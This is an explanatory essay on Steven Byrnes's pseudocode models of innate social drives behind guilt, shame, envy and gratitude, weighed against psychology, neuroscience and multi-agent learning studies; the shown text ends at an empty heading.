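These results count against the simplest kind of norm penalty. Participants made the same sort of mistake each time and couldn't control the shock's strength, yet they felt guiltier when it was stronger. The results also count against sympathy as the only explanation, because participants felt guiltier when fewer people shared the blame, even though this didn't make the shock hurt more.

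They are less able to rule out fear of disapproval, since a victim in greater pain might blame you more. But if the effect of harm comes mainly from Sympathy Reward and the effect of responsibility mainly from Approval Reward, Byrnes's explanation of private guilt may explain private shame better. You might feel ashamed about the bowl because you imagine your friend finding out, and guilty because you imagine her missing it.

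Guilt and shame both made participants give more money, but guilt had about twice the effect. Participants rated the two feelings about equally strong on average, so the difference wasn't due to stronger guilt. The model that best fit their choices divided the harm by the number of people who had made a mistake. A level 4 shock, the strongest, counted as 4 if only the participant was wrong and as 1 if all four people were. The model correctly predicted 31 percent of the payments, compared with 9 percent for guessing.

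*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* found that activity in the posterior insula and the striatum varied with this divided measure of harm. Activity in areas involved in thinking about other minds, including the temporoparietal junction, also differed in people whose shame depended more on responsibility. This fits the idea that shame involves imagining what others think of you. However, these areas take part in many other tasks, so activity in them isn't enough to identify the motive behind a feeling. The scans also can't test Byrnes's proposed circuit directly, because it would be in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

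Other research links shame to hiding and evasion. Byrnes suggests that embarrassed people look away or cover their faces because eye contact raises arousal in both people, which makes the other person's disapproval stronger and more painful. Avoiding eye contact reduces both effects.

### Paying with pain

People who feel guilty sometimes hurt themselves, which does nothing to repair the harm they did. In *Moral Masochism*, Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues had people write about a past event that made them feel guilty, a time they felt sad, or something neutral, and then let them give themselves electric shocks. Those who had written about guilt chose stronger shocks than the others. In the guilt group, those who chose the strongest shocks also felt the most relief from guilt.

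The relief is hard to interpret because people chose their own shocks. Those who felt guiltiest may have chosen the strongest ones and also had the most guilt to lose. Strong pain might also distract people from what they did. But the choice of stronger shocks, which helped nobody, is hard to explain if guilt comes only from sympathy, because sympathy should make people want to help the victim.

Byrnes explains self-punishment as a way to satisfy the victim's anger. If your friend learned the truth about the bowl, she might want you to suffer for it. He thinks your suffering can satisfy this wish, much as eating satisfies hunger. For example, someone who wins a bar fight usually stops once his opponent is down. People learn from experience that anger works this way. So if you want your friend to forgive you quickly, you have a reason to make yourself suffer, preferably while thinking about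 her. Satisfying her anger also gives her a good feeling, which should help move you back towards "friend" in her brain.

*An Evolutionary Account of Guilt* attributes the victim's response to empathy. When people see someone in distress, their empathy tends to make them less angry and more willing to help. If you hurt a friend and show her how bad you feel, she may start to comfort you.

In Byrnes's circuit, a friend you have wronged should look satisfied by your guilt if she currently sees you as an enemy, and pained by it if she sees you as a friend. Both could happen within one conversation, if she starts out angry and then begins to feel sorry for you.

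Neither account directly explains why people punish themselves when the victim will never know. Byrnes could say that they imagine the victim watching, just as they imagine being caught. If guilt is a norm penalty, it is unclear why someone already suffering from the penalty would want to suffer more. The reader who raised private guilt suggested an experiment varying both the chance of discovery and the chance to appease the victim.

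### Why guilt might survive

Guilt also looks like a disadvantage in evolution, because a person without it could behave well when it helped them and cheat when it didn't, without feeling bad about cheating. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides suggested that guilt changes how much weight you give to someone else's welfare. For example, if you refuse to share food with your sister and she becomes ill, feeling terrible about it makes you more likely to share next time.

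In *Guilt*, the blogger Yvain objects that people can also feel guilty when a selfish plan works perfectly. A prince who murders his brother for the throne may feel guilty even though he hasn't miscalculated anything. Yvain proposes that guilt makes people trustworthy in a way that others can see. If clients know that a lawyer will suffer badly from guilt whenever he cheats them, they can trust him even if he doesn't care about them. But anyone can claim to feel guilty, so the suffering has to be visible and so damaging that a cheat wouldn't gain by faking it.

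Suppose two partners interact ten times. Each earns 3 points whenever both cooperate. You cheat your partner the first time, which earns you 5 points, and cooperate after that whenever your partner is willing to. If you show no guilt, your partner stops cooperating and you earn only 1 point each time. With these invented numbers, your totals would be:

| After cheating once | Your total |
|---|---|
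| You show no guilt | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| You give up 3 points as penance, and your partner forgives you | 5 − 3 + 9 × 3 = 29 |
| You fake guilt at no cost, and your partner forgives you | 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 |

Feeling guilt serves people much better than showing no remorse, but only if their partner can tell that the guilt is real. If faking works, people who fake guilt do best and should eventually replace those who feel it.

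In 2025, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han simulated populations of simple software agents, some of which punished themselves after harming another agent. According to Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, this kind of guilt could be a stable strategy that benefited the agents and increased cooperation. The researchers programmed the self-punishment directly, so it didn't depend on sympathy or a fear of discovery. The result suggests that evolution could favor a direct penalty for harming others, but a simulation can't show that people have one.

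Survivor's guilt is harder to explain as a penalty for breaking norms. Someone whose brother falls to his death on a hike may feel guilty without having broken any rule. Yvain suggests that such guilt once protected survivors from suspicion. If people can see that you would suffer more from your brother's death than you could gain by it, they have less reason to think you killed him. The guilt would benefit you as long as it hurt less than the punishment you might otherwise face.

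Yvain predicts that survivors will feel guiltier if they were alone with the person who died, or if they stood to inherit money. Approval Reward could produce the same pattern, because both circumstances make it easier to imagine being blamed. Sympathy alone would not explain an effect of inheritance. Yvain knew of no study that had tested either prediction.

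## Envy

Byrnes's first example of the symbol grounding problem was a friend's trophy. In *“Little glimpses of empathy” as the foundation for social emotions*, a talk from 2020, his friend Rita has won a trophy and he hasn't, which makes him jealous. (Psychologists would call this envy, and keep "jealousy" for the fear of losing someone to a rival, but people often use the words interchangeably.)

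*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) originally used envy as its opening example. According to the essay's changelog, Byrnes had replaced it by July 2024 with the wish to be liked and admired, because he had come to doubt that envy was a social instinct.

### The rule he gave up

The essay still contains his sketch of a circuit for envy, which he calls massively oversimplified:

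- **IF** you aren't happy,
- **AND** you sense that someone else is happy,
- **THEN** issue a negative reward.

You sense another person's happiness through a transient empathetic simulation, so Rita's delight would reach the Steering Subsystem as a signal of pleasure. Unlike spite, this rule doesn't require an enemy, which is an advantage because people envy their friends.

But the rule depends only on how people feel, and envy seems to depend on what they have. If you are in a bad mood at lunch and Sally is enjoying a plate of liver, which you hate, the rule gives you a negative reward for her pleasure. You might find her cheerfulness annoying, but you wouldn't envy her the liver. If Sally is crying over a scraped knee but has a juice box that you would love, the rule does nothing. It also does nothing when a contented man sees his neighbor's new boat, because he is already happy.

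Adding conditions to the rule might fix these cases, but Byrnes doesn't mention any. He seems to have dropped the rule because he thought of an explanation that needs no social circuit.

### Craving a juice box

He now thinks envy is a kind of craving, an anxious frustration that people feel when they badly want something, are vividly reminded of it, and can't have it. In his main example, Sally has a juice box and you don't:

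1. You have drunk juice before and enjoyed it, so you have a learned desire for it.
2. Seeing Sally drink reminds you of drinking juice yourself.
3. You can't have any, and some innate mechanism turns the blocked desire into an unpleasant feeling.

The same frustration can occur without Sally. If the juice factory has burned down, you may feel just as frustrated in front of the empty shelf where the juice should have been. Or you may have juice and a sandwich in a brown paper bag every day, until a worldwide juice shortage leaves you with only the sandwich, and the bag reminds you of the juice. You wouldn't call either feeling envy, because you have nobody to envy, but Byrnes thinks the innate reaction is the same.

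The two accounts disagree about several simple cases:

| Situation | The 2022 rule | Craving |
|---|---|---|
| You are unhappy, and Sally enjoys juice that you want | Unpleasant | Unpleasant |
| You are unhappy, and Sally enjoys liver, which you hate | Unpleasant | No effect |
| Sally has juice that you want, but she is miserable | No effect | Unpleasant |
| Nobody has juice, and you see the empty shelf | No effect | Unpleasant |

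Craving seems to give the better answer each time. It also avoids the symbol grounding problem, since the brain doesn't have to work out how Sally feels, or even that she is a person. But Byrnes says he doesn't understand the innate mechanism in the third step, so this nonsocial account lacks the kind of circuit sketch he gave for the social account it replaces.

Envy becomes social when you blame Sally. In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains that people who cause you unpleasant feelings tend to move from "friend" towards "enemy". You then feel motivated to find an excuse to blame Sally and pick a fight with her.

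His compassion circuit would then turn your frustration into resentment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your arousal is 0.5, Sally's pleasure is 0.8, and you start out mildly friendly towards her, at +0.2. By the earlier formula, her enjoyment gives you a reward of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.08. If your frustration lowers your friendliness to −0.2, the same enjoyment gives you −0.08, and you would be pleased if she dropped the juice. So the resentment of another's happiness that the old rule was meant to describe can still occur, but it results from the craving.

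Byrnes has become more confident that envy is not a social instinct, but cites no experiment to support this. In the changelog, he was "no longer so sure" that it was one, and he ended his explanation with "I could be wrong." In the later reply, he said he didn't think it was one. A passage later in his essay still lists envy, next to schadenfreude, as a case where a glimpse of someone's happiness makes you unhappy.

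### When a friend wins an award

Envy of a friend is a harder case than the juice example. Suppose a friend wins an award, and although you like her, you feel a stab of envy and perhaps wish she had failed. She isn't an enemy, and the feeling doesn't seem to be about her attention to you, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of Byrnes's four kinds of social reward.

The reader quoted *Some affective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes* (Tesser and Millar, 1988). According to their model, when someone outperforms you at something that matters to you, it threatens your view of yourself more if you are close to that person. This is a claim of the model, not an experimental result, but many people will recognize it. Byrnes answered with the juice box example and didn't explain why closeness should matter.

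Craving easily explains why the prize has to matter to you. You can't crave a violin prize if you don't care about playing the violin. Craving can also explain some of the effect of closeness. You will hear much more about a friend's prize than about a stranger's, and you may see it on her shelf every week. She is also probably like you. Psychologists have found that people feel more envious the more they think "it could have been me", which is easy to think about a friend who started lessons in the same year.

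If these explanations are right, though, a friend causes more envy only because they are a very effective reminder of the prize. A stranger who was equally like you, and whose prize you heard about equally often, should cause the same envy. If the friend's prize still hurt more, a craving for the prize wouldn't be enough to explain the difference.

Byrnes could then appeal to Approval Reward. Perhaps you crave admiration, and the prize is only a way to get it. A friend's success would hurt because the people whose opinions matter most to you are now admiring her, and you can imagine them comparing you with her, whereas they may never hear of the stranger. This is probably his best answer, and it doesn't require a separate drive for envy. But it makes this kind of envy depend on a social drive, so the claim that envy isn't social would hold for envy over juice boxes but not for envy over awards.

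The wish that she had failed is harder to explain. The reader suggested that the friend–enemy parameter might measure how someone is likely to affect your status, so that a friend who rises can briefly become a threat. In Byrnes's version, anything unpleasant that she causes could push her towards "enemy". But a close friend starts with a higher value. If envy lowers the parameter by 0.3, an acquaintance might go from +0.1 to −0.2, while your best friend goes from +0.9 to +0.6 and is still clearly a friend.

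Byrnes's account therefore seems to predict that people bear less ill will toward those they are close to, even if envying them is more painful. This is compatible with Tesser and Millar's claim, which is about the threat to your self-image. It would be a problem for Byrnes if people wished failure on their best friends more often than on acquaintances. He could say that the parameter flips briefly while you think of your friend only as the person who beat you, but that flexibility already makes his theory hard to test.

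### Is envy a comparison?

Psychologists and philosophers mostly treat comparison as part of envy. On a typical definition, you envy someone similar to you who is better off in a way that matters to your sense of who you are. Byrnes explains envy without this comparison. Sally's juice bothers you because you want juice, and it would bother you just as much if you had more of everything else than she did.

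Salice and Montes Sánchez argue in *Envy and Us* that hostile envy has two causes, a sense of impotence and a perceived violation of a principle of equality. The first is close to Byrnes's condition that you can't have what you want. As an example of the second, if a teacher gives every child a juice box and runs out before reaching you, you may feel that you should have had one too. If another child bought hers with money she earned by washing cars, you have less reason to feel that way, although you want the juice just as much.

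Byrnes would expect the frustration to be equally strong in both cases. He could attribute any extra anger to blame, but Sally is no more to blame when the teacher makes a mistake than when she works hard. If children resented her more when the teacher had skipped them, a sense of equality would explain it better than craving does.

Researchers have found that envy directs attention to the envied person and improves memory for information about them, whereas someone who craves juice should attend mainly to the juice. This favors comparison only slightly, because people have good reason to study anyone they see as a rival, whatever started the rivalry.

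Ordinary envy may well mix several of these feelings. In a study of people whose neighbors had won the lottery, people said they regretted not having played and felt envy and jealousy towards the winners. The regret fits a blocked desire for the money, and the envy may be the same frustration linked to a neighbor. The envy may also come from having less than the neighbor.

### A formula for disliking unequal shares

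The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt wrote the comparison into a formula. It gives the utility that one of N players gets from a set of payments:

U = r − α/(N − 1) × (sum of others' leads over you) − β/(N − 1) × (sum of your leads over others)

Here r is your own payment, alpha (α) is how much you mind being behind, and beta (β) is how much you mind being ahead. Anyone paid the same as you adds nothing to either sum. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the two penalties as simplified models of envy and guilt.

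Suppose you receive $4, Ann receives $10 and Ben receives $1. Let α be 0.8 and β be 0.4, which are invented values.

1. Ann is 6 ahead of you. The envy penalty is 0.8/2 × 6 = 2.4.
2. You are 3 ahead of Ben. The guilt penalty is 0.4/2 × 3 = 0.6.
3. Your utility is 4 − 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.

If all three of you received $2, no penalties would apply and your utility would be 2. So you would give up half your money to make the shares equal, even though the group's total would fall from $15 to $6.

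Craving doesn't obviously predict this, since $2 brings you no closer to having $10. Byrnes would need to add anger at Ann and a reason for it. This suggests a way to test the two accounts against each other. If Ann chose the division, you can blame her, and both accounts allow you to pay to leave her with less. If a roll of the dice gave her the money, the formula predicts the same choice, because it depends only on the payments. Byrnes's account predicts that you would be less willing to pay, although people can also resent someone for being lucky.

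Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is usually larger than β, meaning that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. They also note that the model has explained behavior in a variety of laboratory games. However, a formula can describe people's choices well without matching anything their brains compute.

### Agents that hate to fall behind

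Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave these penalties to artificial agents that learned by trial and error. Five agents at a time played one of two games in which each apple was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples stopped growing if waste filled a distant water supply, and an agent that left to clean it missed the chance to eat. In Harvest, apples grew back faster near other apples, and a patch never recovered once the agents had eaten every apple in it. In both games, agents could fine one another with a beam.

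The original formula compares final payments, but these agents ate their apples at different moments. An agent that ate one second after its neighbor would have counted as behind and then as ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which old apples gradually faded:

new total = fade × old total + latest reward

Their search over settings got its best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With five players, an agent one apple behind a single other agent lost 5/4 = 1.25 points, more than an apple was worth, while an agent one apple ahead of a single other agent lost only 0.0125 points. The penalty recurred at every step until the totals evened out.

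Agents without either penalty did badly in both games. The penalties helped in different places:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead ("guilt") | Clearly more cooperation | A small improvement |
| Dislike of being behind ("envy") | No more cooperation | A much larger improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

Hughes and colleagues attribute envy's success in Harvest to its timing. Taking too many apples brings an immediate reward, but the damage appears much later, when learning algorithms have difficulty connecting it with its cause. An envious agent loses reward as soon as another agent pulls ahead, and immediately fines that agent, giving it a reason to stop. Cleanup requires somebody to do extra work, and a fine may be a poor way to teach an agent what work to do.

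The experiment shows that envy could be useful to a group, which is one reason evolution might have favored it. It is not evidence that people have such a drive. The agents received everyone's running totals directly, so they never had to work out how well anyone else was doing. The agents without penalties also lacked the frustration and blame that Byrnes describes. An agent that craved apples and got angry with whoever ate them might have punished greedy agents just as promptly.

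The envious agents' social term lowered their reward when others were doing well. Several years later, Yoshida and Man gave their agents the opposite term, which lowered their reward when their partner was in need.

### Comparison, craving or disappointment

There is a third possibility, which is easy to confuse with the other two. Seeing what someone else gets can raise your expectations, and you may then be disappointed with your own share. For two people, a disappointment penalty looks almost the same as Fehr and Schmidt's envy penalty:

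- comparison: α × (what Ann got − what you got)
- disappointment: α × (what you expected − what you got)

If you got $4 and Ann's $10 led you to expect $10 too, the disappointment penalty and the comparison penalty are both 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If somebody tells you in advance that you will get $4 whatever happens to Ann, the disappointment penalty falls to 0, but the comparison penalty is still 4.8.

Experiments on animals have to deal with this problem because animals can't say what is bothering them. In a well-known design, a capuchin monkey gets a piece of cucumber while its neighbor gets a grape, which capuchins like much better. If the first monkey refuses the cucumber, it might resent its neighbor, but it might also have expected a grape or simply want the one it can see. In their simplest forms, the three explanations predict different reactions in other conditions:

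| What happens before the monkey gets cucumber | Comparison | Craving | Disappointed expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor eats a grape | Upset | Upset | Upset |
| The experimenter puts a grape in an empty cage | Not upset | Upset | Upset if it expected the grape |
| A neighbor eats a grape, but this monkey has learned that it always gets cucumber | Upset | Upset | Not upset |
| The monkey used to get grapes, but can't see any now, and has no neighbor | Not upset | Upset if something reminds it of grapes | Upset |

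The empty cage matters most for Byrnes's view because it removes the neighbor but keeps the grape. If monkeys refused as often without a neighbor as with one, that would favor his view. More refusals with a neighbor would favor the comparison explanation, unless the neighbor's eating made the grape more noticeable. An experimenter could check this by having a machine crush the grape in the empty cage, with as much noise and smell as a monkey eating it.

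Recordings from single neurons need similar controls. Suppose a neuron in a macaque's lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding, becomes less active when another monkey is about to get juice. The drop could be a sign of envy, and the neuron is in the part of the brain where Byrnes expects social drives to be. But if the two monkeys usually take turns, juice for one means none for the other, and the drop may only reflect the first monkey's lower chance of getting the next drink. The experimenter would have to keep that chance constant, and also test whether the neuron responds the same way when the juice goes into a bottle instead of to the second monkey. Even if the neuron passed both tests, its activity might only reflect what the other monkey gets. To show that the first monkey finds the other's juice unpleasant, the experimenter could let it choose whether to prevent the delivery.

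Brain scans of people add a further difficulty, because a person in a scanner can compare, crave and feel disappointed within the same few seconds. Suppose you read about a former classmate who has the career you wanted. Activity in a region that responds to pain or conflict would fit all three reactions. If you then read about a misfortune that befell him, activity in the brain's reward system would look like schadenfreude, but the kind of misfortune matters. If he lost the job you craved, you may just be relieved that nothing reminds you of it any more. If he got food poisoning and kept the job, craving alone wouldn't explain your pleasure. You would have to see him as an enemy already, or enjoy seeing him brought down to your level.

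## Gratitude

When a friend gives you tickets to a sold-out concert, you probably feel grateful and want to do something for her in return. A reader of *Social drives 1* told Byrnes that this urge didn't seem to come from Approval Reward, because it feels more like a debt than like enjoying someone's good opinion. They asked whether gratitude depends on the same circuit as approval or on a separate one that keeps track of debts.

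Byrnes answered with two tentative explanations, which could both be true.

### Friendship and regret

Call the friend Nina. One explanation, which we can call the friendship route, depends on Sympathy Reward:

1. Nina gives you the tickets, so something good happens to you because of her.
2. You come to see her as more of a friend. You also notice her more, and more seems to depend on your dealings with her, since other good things might follow.
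3. Her happiness becomes more rewarding to you.
4. You do something to make her happy.

A single favor could have a large effect because it can raise both your friendliness and your arousal, which Byrnes's circuit multiplies together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tickets raise your friendliness towards Nina from 0.3 to 0.6 and your arousal from 0.4 to 0.5. If her pleasure is 0.8, your reward from it rises from 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.1, to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.24.

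The other explanation, the regret route, depends on Approval Reward:

1. You recognize, perhaps not consciously, that if you do nothing, Nina will end up worse off for having dealt with you. If you return the favor, she will end up better off.
2. She will know this too, and will associate the feeling with you.
3. You would much rather she were glad of her kindness than sorry about it.
4. You return the favor.

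Byrnes gives an example from his own life. A man who was important to him went out of his way to help, and it turned out to be a giant waste of the man's time. This wasn't really Byrnes's fault, but he felt horrible and lost a lot of sleep. It hurt most to imagine that the man was secretly annoyed and regretted ever getting in touch, even if he was too nice to say so. Byrnes adds that he is "kinda neurotic" and doesn't want to generalize from himself.

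The regret route is a good answer to the reader, because Approval Reward can punish as well as reward. You can dread losing Nina's good opinion without enjoying it, and the dread would end once you had repaid her, as a debt does. But this route doesn't explain why gratitude often feels warm. The friendship route explains the warmth, but not why people feel that they are even after returning a favor, since Nina is still your friend then and her happiness should be as rewarding as before. So the two routes may explain two different feelings.

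### An emotion for trading favors

Evolutionary biologists have a reason to expect people to keep track of favors given and received. Reciprocal altruism means helping someone at a loss to yourself when they may help you later. If a favor takes 2 points from the giver and gives the receiver 10, two people who each do the other a favor both gain 8. But someone who accepts a favor and never returns it gains 10.

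Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, used a model to show how natural selection can work against cheats, who accept help without returning it. He proposed that gratitude is one of several adaptations that regulate the exchange of favors in humans, along with sympathy, trust, suspicion and some aspects of guilt. On this account, gratitude evolved because people who felt it repaid favors and so kept receiving them.

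This suggests a dedicated mechanism but doesn't require one. Trivers applied the same model to birds' warning cries and to animals that clean parasites off other animals, without needing to assume that these animals feel grateful. Natural selection could have produced repayment through a special circuit, or through a general one that makes people care about anyone who helps them. Byrnes's account would be a version of the general one.

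The psychologist Michael McCullough treats gratitude as a moral emotion, one that responds to good behavior and encourages more of it. According to *An Adaptation for Altruism*, people feel grateful when someone intentionally and voluntarily makes a sacrifice to help them. Gratitude makes them want to repay the giver, and their thanks encourage the giver to be generous again. Gratitude also makes them more generous to third parties, and evolution may have favored this too.

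Generosity to third parties is hard for Byrnes to explain. If Nina's tickets make you kinder to a stranger on the train, that kindness doesn't make Nina happier or give her less to regret. Byrnes thinks that people who resemble your past helpers also come to seem like friends, so he could say that you now see people in general as a little friendlier. But the stranger would then have to resemble Nina in some way that mattered.

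### What a favor costs and what it is worth

Gratitude grows for different reasons in the two routes. In the friendship route, Nina becomes more of a friend because she improved your life, so your gratitude should depend mostly on how much the tickets are worth to you. In the regret route, it depends on how much she gave up.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposing Gratitude*, separately varied how much pain a favor spared someone and how much the helper paid to do it. They analyzed data from 31 students, who each played 111 rounds with three partners while lying in a brain scanner. In each round, a partner supposedly chose whether to give up bonus money to spare the student an electric shock. The shock had four levels of strength, and the price of preventing it had five, from nothing to the whole bonus. The partners were working with the researchers, who had fixed their choices in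 advance.

After each round, the student divided 20 yuan with the partner. Students knew that the partners weren't aware of this, so they had no reason to suspect that a partner was helping in the hope of a payment. After the scan, they rated how grateful they had felt for each combination of shock and price. The researchers summarized the ratings with a formula:

gratitude = k × cost to the helper + (1 − k) × benefit to you

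On average, k was 0.72, so cost had more weight than benefit. If one partner gives up the whole bonus (cost 4) to prevent the weakest shock (benefit 1), the formula gives 0.72 × 4 + 0.28 × 1 = 3.16. If another partner gives up a quarter of the bonus (cost 1) to prevent the strongest shock (benefit 4), the formula gives 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 4 = 1.84.

The greater influence of cost favors the regret route, but only moderately. The cost could be zero, whereas every shock hurt at least a little, so cost may have had more influence partly because it varied more. The friendship route can also explain an effect of cost, because someone who gives up a whole bonus for you clearly cares how you feel, which should make them seem more of a friend. And if regret were the whole explanation, the strength of the shock should have made little difference.

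Gratitude also seems to be more than pleasure at a gift. In another scanning experiment, people imagined that they needed money and someone helped them. *Neural responses to intention and benefit appraisal are critical in distinguishing gratitude* reports that gratitude exceeded joy most clearly when the helper strongly intended to help but the gift was worth little.

In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, rose with the benefit, and activity in the temporoparietal junction rose with the helper's cost. Activity in an area near the front of the cingulate cortex tracked the combined score, more strongly in people who often feel grateful. Fox, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Neural correlates of gratitude*, had linked gratitude to much the same area by asking people to imagine receiving gifts like those that Holocaust survivors described, such as food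 and shelter. But they found no area where activity tracked either the giver's effort or the benefit alone.

Yu and colleagues expected signals about cost and benefit to meet in the cingulate area. Their connectivity analysis only partly confirmed this, because high cost strengthened just one connection, in one condition, and high benefit did not strengthen any.

The researchers also asked why gratitude led some students to repay more money than others. When these students received help, two neighboring parts of their cingulate cortex responded more strongly. Earlier research had linked one part to avoiding guilt and the other to valuing rewards that someone else receives. The researchers couldn't tell whether the students repaid their partners to avoid feeling guilty or out of goodwill. Byrnes's two routes differ in nearly the same way, so we can't use the scans to decide between them either.

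### The parts of indebtedness

Some favors come with an obvious motive. If Victor, a supplier who wants a contract from your company, gives you the same tickets, you may well feel that you owe him something, but that feeling is probably different from gratitude.

Gao, Jolly and colleagues (2024), in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, argue that indebtedness has two parts. One is guilt about burdening someone who cares about you, which usually comes with gratitude. The other is obligation, the pressure to repay someone who expects it. (The guilt-aversion model concerns disappointed expectations, so what it calls guilt is closer to obligation here.)

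In an initial survey, 1,619 Chinese students answered questions about help they had received or refused. When asked where indebtedness comes from, 92 percent chose guilt about burdening the helper and 39 percent chose pressure from the helper's ulterior motives (they could choose both).

In the next experiment, 108 students each faced 20 seconds of painful shocks in every round. An anonymous helper had supposedly spent part of a 20-yuan budget to shorten the shocks. The student then guessed how much the helper expected back and decided how much to return from a budget of 25 yuan. Some helpers had supposedly known that the student could repay them, while others had believed that repayment was impossible. In fact, students could always repay, and a computer had set the amount of help.

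The researchers estimated how the students' ratings changed when the helper had known about repayment:

| Rating | Change |
|---|---|
| How much the helper expects back | +0.53 |
| How much the helper cares | −0.31 |
| Obligation | +0.30 |
| Gratitude | −0.27 |
| Guilt | −0.25 |
| Indebtedness overall | −0.09 |

Indebtedness hardly changed because obligation rose while guilt fell. This could also explain why the psychologist Jo-Ann Tsang found in 2006 that people were more grateful to kind helpers than to selfish ones but felt about equally indebted to both. Chen (2025), in *Grateful or indebted?*, describes a successful replication, in which the helper's intentions again affected gratitude more than indebtedness. If Gao and colleagues are right, people felt a different mix of guilt and obligation toward each kind of helper, and a single question about indebtedness did not separate the two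 feelings.

When students could refuse help, they refused 37 percent of the time if the helper had known about repayment and 30 percent of the time if the helper had not. This suggests that people avoid obligation where they can.

### How much to pay back

Gao and colleagues also built a model of how much people repay:

U = θ × S + (1 − θ) × (φ × G + (1 − φ) × O)

- S is the value of keeping the money, and θ (theta) is how greedy you are.
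- G stands for gratitude and guilt together. It is highest when your repayment matches how much the helper seems to care.
- O stands for obligation. It is highest when you repay what the helper expects.
- φ (phi) is how much weight you give to G compared with O.

The model assumes that a helper who knows about repayment expects to get back exactly what they spent, and that this makes them seem less caring. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how much less caring they seem. G and O each fall with the square of the distance from its own ideal repayment, so for someone with no greed, the best choice is a weighted average of the two ideals.

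Suppose a helper spends 10 of their 20 yuan on you, you have 25 yuan, and κ is 0.4:

| | Helper thought repayment was impossible | Helper knew you could repay |
|---|---|---|
| Amount expected | 0 | 10 |
| Perceived care | 10/20 = 0.5 | (10 − 0.4 × 10)/20 = 0.3 |
| Repayment that matches the care | 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 |
| You repay, if φ = 0.7 | 8.75 | 8.25 |
| You repay, if φ = 0.2 | 2.50 | 9.50 |

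Someone who responds mostly to care repays both helpers about equally, though for different reasons, while someone who responds mostly to obligation gives little to a helper who expected nothing. The students as a group were closer to the first pattern, since what the helper knew only slightly changed how much they repaid.

The model accounted for 79 percent of the variation in repayments. It did better than versions with only care or only obligation, and than a model in which people simply dislike unequal payments. But it can't separate gratitude from guilt, because both increase repayment. The participants were all Chinese students, and Gao and colleagues suggest that guilt may be a larger part of indebtedness in East Asia than in the West.

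In a repeat of the experiment, 53 students played the game in a brain scanner. Feelings of obligation were correlated with activity in the temporoparietal junction. The earlier study had found that this region also responds to the helper's cost, which increases gratitude, so activity there can't show whether someone feels grateful or obliged. Brain activity alone predicted repayment better than chance, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.19.

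Both games also asked participants to divide money with the helper in every round, which may have suggested that they should. In *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*, Peng, Malafosse and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat a well-known experiment in which people who received help became more helpful in return. They found no such effect, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness predicted who reciprocated. Tsang, who reviewed the 2025 replication, mentions a meta-analysis that links gratitude to helping, so the failure may be an exception.

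### The same tickets from Nina and Victor

All of these accounts allow you to give something back to both Nina and Victor. They differ in why you would do it:

| Account | Nina's tickets | Victor's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship route | Her happiness matters more to you | The same, but weaker if his motive makes him seem less of a friend |
| Regret route | You would hate her to regret her gift | You would hate him to regret his, if you care what he thinks |
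| Reciprocal altruism | You repay her to keep a good exchange going | You repay him if the exchange seems worth continuing, perhaps with some suspicion |
| Gratitude as a moral emotion | You are grateful, and may be kinder to other people too | You feel little gratitude, because he did it for himself |
| Two-part indebtedness | You feel grateful, and guilty about what she spent | You feel obliged |

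Victor is the harder case for Byrnes, especially if you dislike him. In Byrnes's circuit, an enemy's displeasure is rewarding, so you would be expected to enjoy keeping the tickets and giving Victor nothing. Yet people often hurry to repay someone they dislike, so as not to owe them anything. Byrnes could say that you imagine people you admire calling you a freeloader, or that you are afraid of what Victor might do. Both explanations are plausible, but they predict that the debt will bother you much less if nobody else knows about the tickets and Victor has no power over you. If it bothered you just as much, a separate ledger of debts would be a better explanation.

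Nina's case allows a different test. Suppose the box office refunds her by mistake and lets her keep the money, so your tickets cost her nothing. She now has little to regret, and you have no reason to feel guilty about burdening her. If your urge to repay her comes mainly from the regret route, it should almost disappear when you hear about the refund. If it comes mainly from the friendship route, it should hardly change, because you still had the evening and she still meant to pay for it. If it comes from a ledger, it might fade or persist, depending on whether the ledger records what she lost or what you received.

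## How these proposals are built and tested

Byrnes tries to write each innate drive as pseudocode, a short program in ordinary words, and checks it against what people already know. He doubts that psychology experiments can settle questions about these drives.

### One program, three constraints

The goal, according to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is pseudocode that people can read and that fits three kinds of evidence at once:

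- **Behavior:** it has to produce what people do and feel, including in everyday life.
- **Evolution:** it has to be something natural selection could have favored.
- **Neuroscience:** there has to be a believable story about how neurons run it.

Byrnes offers his rule for laughter as a simple example. He has also given up some proposals because of the constraints. His rule for envy didn't match how people behave, since nobody envies another person's plate of liver if they would hate to eat it. His rule for admiration was hard to reconcile with neuroscience, because it required the innate parts of the brain to recognize a thought they had no way to detect.

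Byrnes gets ideas from what rodents do to each other without having to learn it. He starts with rodents because so much of what people do comes from learning and culture. A rat may attack, groom or play with another rat, or roll onto its own back. Some signal in the Steering Subsystem must trigger each behavior, and a drive could use the same signal. Byrnes already had the friend–enemy parameter for attacking and grooming, and the laughter rule for play. He had nothing for rolling over, which led him to the drive to be feared.

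Other behavior still needs a program. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes asks why finding someone to blame is so satisfying, and why an angry person wants the other person to know about the anger. He also asks why people who complain to a friend are often less satisfied if the friend offers a solution. In September 2026 he noted that he had made good progress on such questions but hadn't written it up.

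### What a good fit can show

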